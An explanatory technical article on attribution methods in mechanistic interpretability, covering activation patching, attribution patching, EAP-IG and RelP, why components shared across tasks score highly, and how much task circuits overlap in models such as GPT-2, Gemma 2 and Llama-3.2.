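# Attribution scores that control for components shared across tasks

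## How attribution methods score the parts of a language model

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a language model contributes to the model's output on a particular task. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The methods give each part a number, called its attribution score, and researchers usually study only the highest-scoring parts. But some parts contribute to nearly everything a model does. These parts score highly on whichever task a researcher picks, so researchers learn little about that task from their high scores. One possible remedy is to make the scores relative, by measuring how much each part matters for one task compared with others.

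### Components and an example task

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, first turns each token of a prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers add to it through attention heads, which move information between positions (for instance, by copying a name from early in a sentence to its end), and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

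A component is any part of the model that receives a score. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Finer analyses score single neurons or learned features instead. Components only add to the residual stream, so the input to each one is the sum of the earlier ones' outputs. Most of the methods below depend on being able to replace one term of this sum while leaving the others unchanged.

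The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". A convenient measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. These heads and the connections between them form a circuit, the small part of the model that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

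### Activation patching

The most direct way to score a component is to change its output and watch what happens. Activation patching does this with a pair of prompts that differ in one detail which changes the correct answer. The clean prompt here is the sentence above. In the corrupted prompt "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

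1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output, or activation, of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John" and now probably negative.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one and let the later layers recompute.

If the third (patched) run moves the logit difference back towards "Mary", the component carries information about which name is right. The component's score is this shift divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For example, if the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run −1.5, the score is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component.

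The result depends on seemingly minor choices, including how the prompt is corrupted and the direction of patching. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a word instead of replacing it, and Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods pick out different heads on the name task. They recommend replacement, since noise made one head that normally helps look harmful, probably by pushing the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run finds components that are necessary for it. If either of two heads could produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect.

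Activation patching also has a limit that no choice of prompts removes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed. They tested this on one connection in the name circuit, from a head that suppresses the repeated name to a name mover. Changing the first head altered the second one's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The one-at-a-time score therefore seems reliable for that connection, but the result doesn't guarantee that it is reliable for others.

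### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and the bill grows quickly once a researcher wants a score for each head at each token position, or for each neuron. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all the scores together. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference changes as a component's activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same operation that training uses, yields the gradient for every component. The score is the activation difference multiplied by the gradient:

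score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · ∂L/∂a

L is the logit difference, a is the component's activation, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. An activation is a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. Two invented components with two-number activations illustrate the calculation.

| Component | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Difference | Gradient | Score |
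|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 1.0) | (1.5, 0.0) | (0.8, −0.3) | 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.0 × (−0.3) = 1.2 |
| MLP block | (5.0, 4.0) | (4.9, 4.2) | (0.1, −0.2) | (2.0, −0.5) | 0.1 × 2.0 + (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.3 |

If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3, the method predicts that patching the head would raise it to −1.8 and patching the block to −2.7. The MLP block scores low because it does almost the same thing on both prompts, even though it has larger activations and a steeper gradient. A well-chosen pair of prompts therefore already screens out some of the components that both prompts use. How much it screens out depends on the pair. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hold that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

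Scoring every component takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The scores are less accurate, however, because the formula assumes that the logit difference changes linearly between the corrupted activation and the clean one. Nanda found this assumption decent for the output of single heads but bad for the first MLP block and for the residual stream as a whole.

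Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same formula to the connections between components, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). On a small model that completes Python documentation, their estimates matched exact patching only weakly (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yet across three tasks, EAP was better overall at recovering circuits already found by hand than ACDC, a much slower search that uses exact patching. Rough estimates can apparently still rank the right connections near the top. Nanda recommends the method as a quick way to find candidates for more careful tests.

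### What EAP-IG and RelP change

The straight-line assumption can make attribution patching miss a component's effect. Suppose the logit difference stays flat until a component's activation passes 1, then rises by 2 for every further unit. The activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. Exact patching would show an effect of 4, but attribution patching gives the component a score of zero because the gradient at 0 is zero.

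*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this problem with integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input words. Its method, EAP-IG, blends the numbers that represent the two prompts' tokens in several proportions, takes the gradient at each blend, and averages the results. With five evenly spaced blends, and assuming the activation changes in proportion to the blend, the gradients in the example are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which average 1.6. Multiplying by the activation difference of 3 gives a score of 4.8, which is above the true value of 4 but much closer to it than zero. Hanna and colleagues also use five blends in practice.

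On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8, and always more strongly than plain EAP scores did. However, EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and plain EAP better reproduced the exact ranking over the full list of connections. EAP-IG agreed more with exact patching near the very top of the list, which is the part used to build the circuit. It was also the best method on average for locating circuits in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

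RelP (relevance patching; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes a model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the components that produced it, under rules meant to keep the total constant. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats some quantities as fixed: the weights that determine where each head attends, the scaling factor in each normalisation step, and the non-linear part of each activation function. RelP again needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the name task, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each model architecture.

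Both refinements are meant to predict the result of exact patching on the task being studied. Even a perfect prediction would not solve the problem of shared components, because exact patching on one task also gives no information about other tasks.

### From scores to a circuit

To turn scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues average each score over many prompt pairs, take the absolute value, rank the results, and keep the highest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) rank components separately for each example and keep the top K per cent, with K from 1 to 30. At 10 per cent, a circuit in GPT-2 small would contain about 16 of its 156 components.

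Dropping the sign of the scores keeps components that work against the right answer. The name circuit has heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and Hanna and colleagues note that a circuit without its negative components would perform better on the task but describe the model less well. The cut-off K is a convention, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them.

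A ranked list contains only estimates, so researchers check it by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how much the model's performance drops. They call a circuit faithful if the model can still do the task after everything outside the circuit is ablated. They can also ablate the circuit itself and see whether the model fails, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. Removing any tenth of a model is likely to hurt performance, so Li and Subramani compare the drop from ablating the circuit with the drop from ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

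The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the missing output. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and suspected that later components rely on the average value of earlier ones, so a zero disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, in their case similar sentences with three unrelated names. The average removes the information about which name is right but keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. A component that supplies only this constant background could therefore look essential under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. Li and Subramani use zero ablation for their main experiments and repeat them with mean ablation as a check.

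### The proposal to make scores relative

All the methods described so far produce absolute scores, which a researcher computes and ranks for one task without reference to any other. "Absolute" here does not refer to absolute value. A relative score would compare a component's attribution on the target task with its attribution on a set of comparison tasks.

After finding that the circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, Li and Subramani proposed looking for components with high attribution for one task relative to others. They made this proposal in section 6.2 of the first version of their paper, in May 2026, and called it contrastive attribution in the conclusion. In the revised version, they put the idea more generally, and their questions for future work include whether attribution methods could build in some notion of specificity, meaning how much a component matters to one task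 and not to the rest.

Suppose the attention head in the table above, which scores 1.2 on name completion, scores 0.1 on two-digit addition, while another MLP block scores 2.0 on both. Ranking by absolute score puts the block first for either task. A relative score would put the head first for name completion, because the block matters just as much to addition. Ablating the block might still ruin the model's performance on name completion. The proposal would pick out the components that matter more to one task than to others, which can be a very different list from the components that the task depends on.

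## Why shared components score highly on every task

Attribution patching gives a high score to any component whose output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, provided that the model's answer is sensitive to the difference. Some components meet both conditions on almost any task, so an MLP block can score as highly on addition as on name completion.

### What goes into a score

A component has an activation at each token position, so its full score is a sum over positions. Write Δa for the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and g for the gradient of the logit difference. The dot product of two lists of numbers equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them, which gives:

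score = Σ Δa · g = Σ |Δa| × |g| × cos θ

A high score therefore needs a large change and a steep gradient, and the change must point in a direction that moves the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with verb agreement. After "The keys on the table" a model should continue with "are", and after "The key on the table" with "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. They have a large change but almost no gradient, so they score low. A neuron that could affect the verb but responds to both nouns in the same way also scores low, because its change is zero.

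The formula uses only activations from one task's prompts and the gradient from that task's pair of answers. Averaging over thousands of prompt pairs makes the estimate more stable, but all the pairs come from the same task, so the average contains no information about other tasks.

### Early blocks and late blocks

The way researchers build prompt pairs guarantees that some components will score highly on every task. The two prompts must differ in a way that changes the right answer, so a path of altered activations must run from the changed word to the model's output. A component on this path for every task can score on all of them.

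According to Nanda, the first MLP block in GPT-2 small works largely as an extended embedding, meaning that later layers read its output where they would otherwise look up the token itself. Li and Subramani corrupted their prompts differently for each task. They flipped one "true" or "false" for Boolean logic, substituted another sum for addition, and reordered the answers for multiple-choice questions. Each corruption puts a different token at some position, which changes the output of a block like this one there. Later layers read that output, so the gradient is unlikely to be zero.

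The last MLP block adds its output directly to the stream from which the model computes its logits. Apart from the final normalisation step, the gradient there is the output weights for the right token minus those for the wrong token, so it is non-zero whenever those weights differ. A late block therefore scores highly if its output differs between the two prompts in a direction that separates the two answers. A block that helps produce every answer will do this whether the answer is a name, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

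Li and Subramani's smallest circuits, which contain only the top 1 per cent of components, are consistent with both cases. These circuits were mostly in early to middle layers, except for addition in two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where most of the circuit was in the last few layers.

Some attention heads are also shared across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model, Li and Subramani found three heads that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. One of them, in layer 15, directs 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47 per cent to "true" and "false" in Boolean problems, and 47 per cent to the names in name completion. It seems to retrieve whatever the question is about. Another, in layer 4, is harder to explain. On average, it directs 76 per cent of its attention to the marker that opens every text. That marker is the same in both prompts,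 so the head's score must come from its attention to other tokens, or from changes in how much attention the marker receives.

### Large activations

In the first version of their paper, Li and Subramani could not rule out that gradient-based scores favour components with large activations. The formula multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, not the activation itself, so size has no direct effect, but it can have an indirect one. If a component's output has length 100 and shifts by 2 per cent between the prompts, the change has length 2. A component whose output has length 2 would have to change by 100 per cent to match that. Components with large outputs can therefore score highly even when their outputs change by a small percentage.

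The most extreme activations, however, should hardly score at all. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a very few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two entries of the model's internal state, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely constant whatever the input, and the model relies on them as fixed offsets. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they also stay largely constant across tasks in Qwen3-4B, in both value and direction. Because they are nearly constant, their change between two prompts is near zero. At the starting token, the change is exactly zero if both prompts begin with the same token, because activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point.

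*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to a particular MLP block, which produces them when one entry of its input is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). Sun and colleagues call massive activations indispensable, so the model presumably needs this block on every task. Yet attribution patching would give the block little or no credit for producing them. A shared component that makes a large contribution can still score low if that contribution doesn't vary with the detail that differs between the two prompts.

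### Several features in one component

The attribution score of an MLP block is the sum of its neurons' scores. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose one group of them scores 1.5 on name completion and nothing on addition, while a separate group does the reverse. The block then scores 1.5 on both tasks and looks like a shared component, although no neuron contributes to both. A researcher could discover this by scoring the neurons separately.

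Superposition is harder to undo. A network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this noun is plural") than it has neurons by assigning features to overlapping combinations of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose name completion depends on the second feature and addition on the third. If the activation change and the gradient both point along the relevant feature's direction with length 1, the first neuron scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.75 on both tasks. The neuron scores are therefore identical even though the tasks use different features.

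Studying a single task tends to hide the fact that a component has several functions. Nanda points out that features in superposition are usually rare, so on any one prompt a neuron's other features are probably absent and the neuron appears to have one function. Attention heads can also have several functions. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one head continued repeated text in one part of a circuit and attended to the previous token in another.

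Han and colleagues' results suggest that tasks share much of their whole-block components because each block contains many neurons. They scored single neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and kept the top-scoring 0.1 per cent for each of 46 tasks. For tasks from different domains, such as arithmetic and social reasoning, the average overlap was only 3.0 per cent, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

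### Few blocks and a fixed budget

Researchers usually keep a fixed percentage of all components, so the number of MLP blocks matters. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one block, which makes 208 heads and 26 blocks. The top 10 per cent of these 234 components comes to 24. The ranking compares each block with single heads, although a block's score is a sum over thousands of neurons. Under EAP-IG, blocks filled about 22 of the 24 places both on name completion and on a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. Because the model has only 26 blocks, the two circuits had to overlap.

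To judge an overlap, a researcher needs to know how much of it chance would produce. Let a model have N components, and let each of two circuits contain a random fraction K of them. Any given component lands in both circuits with probability K × K, so on average they share K²N components. Together they contain 2KN − K²N different components, since the shared ones should count only once. Dividing the shared number by the total gives:

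overlap = K²N / (2KN − K²N) = K / (2 − K)

At K = 10 per cent, the overlap expected by chance is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 per cent, which Li and Subramani used for comparison in the first version of their paper. At K = 0.1 per cent, it is 0.05 per cent, so even the small overlap that Han and colleagues found between domains is about 60 times the chance level.

The derivation assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected. This is badly wrong for circuits that consist mostly of blocks, as an idealised calculation for Gemma 2 2B shows. Suppose the circuits for two tasks each contain exactly 22 of the model's 26 blocks. Then at least 22 + 22 − 26 = 18 blocks must be in both circuits, however unrelated the tasks are. If exactly 18 are shared, the two circuits cover all 26 blocks, and the overlap among blocks is 18/26, or 0.69. If each circuit also has two heads and they share none,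 the whole circuits share 18 of their 30 distinct components, an overlap of 0.60.

A fairer baseline fixes the number of heads and blocks in each circuit and picks components at random within each type. Two circuits with 22 of the 26 blocks each would share 22 × 22/26, or 18.6, blocks on average. The table applies this baseline to two hypothetical circuits with the same make-up as Gemma's name-completion circuit, with counts rounded to whole components.

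| Share of components kept (K) | Heads | Blocks | Chance overlap, K/(2 − K) | Chance overlap with heads and blocks fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 2 | 22 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 22 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 45 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

At a circuit size of 10 per cent, the simple formula understates the overlap expected by chance by a factor of about 12. Among the Gemma circuits of heads and blocks that Li and Subramani built with EAP-IG at this size, the lowest overlap between any two tasks was 0.62, roughly what choosing components at random within each type would give. The understatement is smaller in models with more heads per layer. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 blocks and 672 heads, the same calculation gives a chance overlap of about 0.17.

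How many blocks are selected also depends on the attribution method. In Gemma 2 2B at 10 per cent, blocks made up 95 per cent of the components that recurred in at least half of the name-completion examples under EAP-IG, but only 19 per cent under RelP.

### Wrong scores and uninformative scores

An attribution score is wrong if it misstates what would happen when a researcher patches the component. Nanda suspects that attribution patching misjudges the first MLP block in GPT-2 small because the block represents about 50,000 separate tokens, and a linear approximation is unlikely to suit anything so discrete. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. Exact patching can expose these errors, and better approximations can reduce them.

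A researcher may learn very little about a task from a shared component's score, even if the score is perfectly accurate. If a component belongs to the circuits of 95 per cent of tasks, finding it in a task's circuit provides log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, of information about which task it is, compared with 4.3 bits for a component that belongs to 5 per cent of circuits. A more accurate score would not change this, because the missing information is about the other tasks.

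Ablating the component on the same task doesn't reveal the problem either, because doing so really does lower performance. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) compares three sequence-continuation tasks, including one with numerals and one with number words. On all three, ablating any of several MLP blocks lowered performance by more than 20 per cent, and ablating block 9 lowered it by more than 90 per cent. These tasks are so similar that block 9 might be specific to continuing sequences.

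Li and Subramani's tasks have less in common, but the shared components were necessary there too. Across five models, ablating a task's EAP-IG circuit at 10 per cent reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, and the extra loss averaged 56 per cent of the original accuracy. For RelP circuits, the extra loss was only 11 per cent. EAP-IG therefore seems to rank its top components highly because the model's accuracy depends on them, not merely because their activations are large.

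Li and Subramani also argue that shared components may be worth studying for their own sake. A model that can apply the same retrieval operation to names, digits and truth values doesn't have to learn a new one for each task, which may partly explain how it handles tasks it wasn't trained on.

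## How much the circuits for different tasks overlap

Researchers first measured the overlap between circuits for tasks they expected to be similar. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared name completion with a task in which the prompt describes three coloured objects and the model must give the colour of one. They used GPT-2 Medium and counted only attention heads. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 0.78. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in how the copying heads find the answer. For names, a few heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while for colours three different heads steer them towards the object in the question.

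Circuits don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues point out that in GPT-2 small, the known circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

Circuits overlap more when the tasks are even more alike. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* identified four attention heads in GPT-2 small that matter for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of them lowered performance by more than a quarter on all three tasks. One head picks out members of a sequence that are in order, and another attends almost entirely to the most recent member.

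In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model on ten string operations, such as copying and reversing, and searched for the individual activations that each operation needs. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, and the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42. The lower figures are hard to interpret because the circuits are large. The largest contained 39 per cent of the activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.24.

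The same experiment shows how a circuit can seem to perform a task that it doesn't. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copying circuit on the swapping task, which exchanges the first and last symbols, its output matched the full model's with a score of 0.64 out of 1. But most of a swapped string is identical to the original, and at the positions where the two answers differ, the score was 0.01.

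The tasks in these studies were chosen because they are similar, so none of the studies could show whether that similarity is why the circuits overlap. Testing this would require tasks with little in common.

### Six tasks and three measures

Li and Subramani's tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They ran 1,000 examples of each task through five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. They used both EAP-IG and RelP to score all heads and MLP blocks, and then to score single MLP neurons.

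Each example has its own top-K circuit. To obtain one circuit for the whole task, Li and Subramani keep the components that appear in the circuits of at least P per cent of the examples. Their main results use K = 10 and P = 50, so a component must be in the top tenth for at least half the examples. They measure consistency by how much of an example's circuit survives this filter:

Reuse@P = components found in at least P% of the examples' circuits / components in one example's circuit

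In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, each example's circuit has 70 components. For addition, 57 components pass the filter, which gives a Reuse of 0.81.

Their second measure, necessity, compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random control set:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If a model scores 90 per cent normally, 60 per cent without the control set and 15 per cent without the circuit, the necessity is 45/90, or 0.5. Necessity alone can't reveal whether the circuit belongs to this task in particular, so Li and Subramani also ablate the other five tasks' circuits and test the model on the original task:

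specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − mean accuracy lost without another task's circuit

In this example, removing a task's own circuit lowers the model's score on that task by 75 points. If removing another task's circuit lowers it by 70 points on average, the gap is only 5 points, even though the task's own circuit is clearly necessary.

The control set has as many heads and as many blocks as the circuit, because matching only the total would be misleading. A Gemma circuit with 22 blocks and two heads would typically be compared with a random set of about three blocks and 21 heads, and the comparison would mostly show that blocks matter more than heads. But when the control is matched by type in this model, at least 18 of its 22 blocks must also be in the circuit. The control therefore does much of the same damage, and the circuit may look less necessary than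 it is.

### Heads and MLP blocks

The table gives the results for both sizes of unit. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other figures are means. The last two columns compare zero ablation with mean ablation.

| Unit | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
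| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, Li and Subramani found circuits that recur from example to example but are barely specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm as ablating the task's own. The average gap between the two is larger under RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the Llama and Qwen models it is between −1.0 and 1.1. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation changes little here, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the disruption that zeroing can cause.

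Some of these gaps could hardly have been larger, because accuracy can't fall below zero. In the first version of the paper, removing either addition's own circuit or another task's circuit from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by 99 points.

This can happen even when the circuits are not nearly identical. The EAP-IG circuits overlap by 0.56 on average across models and pairs of tasks. In the Gemma models, the overlap ranges from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and name completion are identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average is only about 0.35, which is roughly twice what random selection within each type would give but still leaves most components outside the shared part. The specificity gap in that model is still −0.6 points, so the shared components must account for most of the damage.

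Circuits for related tasks overlap more. The two ARC circuits overlap by 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the model and method. Under RelP, the colour task's circuit overlaps with the ARC circuits by 0.46 to 0.86, presumably because all three tasks use the multiple-choice format. But under EAP-IG, the colour task's circuit overlaps about as much with the addition circuit as with the circuits for similar tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap reflects a common algorithm.

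The high consistency should also be discounted somewhat. If a method picked 22 of Gemma's 26 blocks at random for each example, each block would appear in about 85 per cent of the circuits. Every block would then pass a threshold of half, and Reuse would be close to its maximum without any consistent mechanism. The measure is more informative in Llama-3.2-3B, where random selection within each component type would result in all 28 blocks and virtually no heads passing the threshold. Reuse would then be 40 per cent, while the observed values are 79 to 89 per cent. A stricter threshold also makes the measure more informative. The first version of the paper required a component to appear in 97 per cent of examples, a threshold that randomly selected blocks would not meet, and Reuse in Gemma 2 2B was still 48 to 83 per cent.

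Circuits can also be consistent before a model has learned anything. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B, an open model, using copies its developers had saved during training and released. In the first version of the paper, the copy saved before any training had a Reuse of 56 to 59 per cent across the six tasks at a threshold of 95 per cent, which is 15 or 16 of the 27 components in each circuit. The model has 16 MLP blocks, so the most likely explanation is that blocks outrank heads even when the weights are random. In the revised version, Reuse was highest early in training, at 44 to 67 per cent over the first 32 billion tokens. It later fell to 26 per cent or less on every task and stayed there until the final training stage.

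### Components that only one circuit contains

To study the components that tasks don't share, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared core, which both contain, and two task-only sets, which hold each circuit's remaining components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit has 57 components and shares an average of 26 with another task's circuit, leaving 31 in the task-only set. Li and Subramani ablated each set separately and compared the task-only set with a random set of the same size and make-up from the rest of the model.

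Ablating the shared core caused the largest drop in accuracy. Ablating the task-only set did no more harm than ablating its control, except on addition. The components that distinguish one circuit from another therefore seem to contribute little by themselves. Li and Subramani suggest they are either noise from the attribution method or components that help with the task but can't support it alone.

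Addition also stands out at K = 1 per cent (seven components in Llama-3.2-3B), where its circuit is specific in most of the models. This may be because addition is the only arithmetic task of the six. If the comparison tasks included subtraction, the same components might be shared.

The first version of the paper proposed contrastive attribution. It used plain attribution patching and gave a more favourable assessment of the task-only components. The revised result weakens the case for contrastive attribution, at least for heads and blocks, because if the components outside the shared core do no more than a random set, a score that favours them could end up ranking noise.

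However, splitting circuits into sets is cruder than computing a relative score. If the cut-off is 24 components, a head that ranks 24th for names and 25th for addition counts as name-only, although it matters almost equally to both tasks. A block that scores five times as high for names as for addition counts as shared if it makes both lists. A relative score would instead treat the head as shared and the block as specific to names. The split also compares only two tasks at a time, so a component in the task-only set for names and addition may well belong to the other four circuits. The experiment therefore tests components that fall on different sides of a cut-off, which may not be the ones whose attribution differs most between the tasks.

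Fewer components are common to all six tasks. Llama-3.2-3B has 17, of which three are heads and 14 are MLP blocks. Two of the heads are the ones in layers 4 and 15 described above. The third, in layer 9, divides its attention almost equally between the marker and the body of the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do. A September revision of the paper listed 22 shared components, including three heads, of which only the one in layer 9 is among the current three. The case study examines attention patterns, which MLP blocks don't have, so the function of most of the shared components remains unknown.

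### Neurons and sparse features

Neuron circuits for different tasks, by contrast, barely overlap. The overlap is at most 0.19 for every pair except the two ARC tasks, where it is 0.35 to 0.56. The specificity gap rises to 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP, so a task loses much more accuracy when its own neurons are ablated than when another task's are. Mean ablation makes the gaps somewhat larger. The gaps shrink as the circuits grow, to 18.1 and 14.8 points at K = 30 per cent, presumably because larger circuits include more neurons that contribute to several tasks.

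But few neurons recur from one example to the next. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, and only around 850 of them appear in at least half the examples. That is still far more than chance would produce, since if the circuits were random, each neuron would be in about a tenth of them and almost none would be in half. The recurring neurons also matter a good deal, since the necessity of neuron circuits is about 0.5. Low Reuse means only that most of what a method selects for one example is specific to that example.

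Neurons may not be the right unit, because superposition spreads a feature over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the features themselves. Each is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a large dictionary. Li and Subramani used a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. The reconstruction is imperfect, so they added the missing part back as a fixed error term, which kept the model's output unchanged until they ablated something. Most latents get a score of zero because they are inactive on any one prompt or equally active on both prompts of a pair. The top K per cent therefore means the top K per cent of the 10,700 to 31,100 latents with non-zero scores.

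The latents were about as specific as neurons. The gaps below are percentages of each task's original accuracy, not percentage points, and all figures are for Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG.

| Unit | Mean Reuse | Mean specificity gap | Mean circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% | 22–24 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Latents | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

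Latents achieve the same specificity as neurons with about a tenth as many units. They are also more consistent on average, mostly because of addition, where Reuse rises from 4 per cent for neurons to 41 per cent for latents. For Boolean logic and the two ARC tasks, Reuse is only 2 to 5 per cent. The dictionary's size does not explain the low consistency, because with four times as many latents per layer, Reuse was the same on two tasks and slightly lower on addition.

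The tasks fall into two sharply different groups, which the averages don't show. Ablating a task's own latents or neurons removes all accuracy on addition, and 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy on the colour task and the ARC tasks. Ablating another task's units removes 26 to 31 per cent of accuracy on these four tasks. For Boolean logic and name completion, ablating the task's own units has no more effect than ablating another task's, whether the units are latents or neurons. Boolean logic couldn't have shown a difference, because Gemma 2 2B answers only 51 per cent of those questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing.

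On name completion, Gemma still answered every example correctly after Li and Subramani ablated all 256 latents in the task's circuit. When they instead ablated each example's own top latents, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. The per-example sets were more than four times as large, so some additional damage was expected, but the difference is very large. Li and Subramani conclude that the latents shared across examples represent the sentence template, while the ones that select the name differ between examples.

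Ablating latents can also miss part of what a task needs. The error term, which stayed in place during the ablations, contained between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. A feature that the autoencoder failed to learn would therefore survive the ablation.

### Why finer units trade consistency for specificity

Much of the contrast between blocks and neurons follows from how attribution scores add up. A block can look shared across tasks because separate groups of its neurons serve different tasks, and it can look consistent within a task because separate groups serve different examples. Suppose a block has three groups of neurons, each active for a different third of the names in the name task. The block scores highly on every example, so its Reuse is perfect, but each group appears in only a third of the examples and fails the threshold of half.

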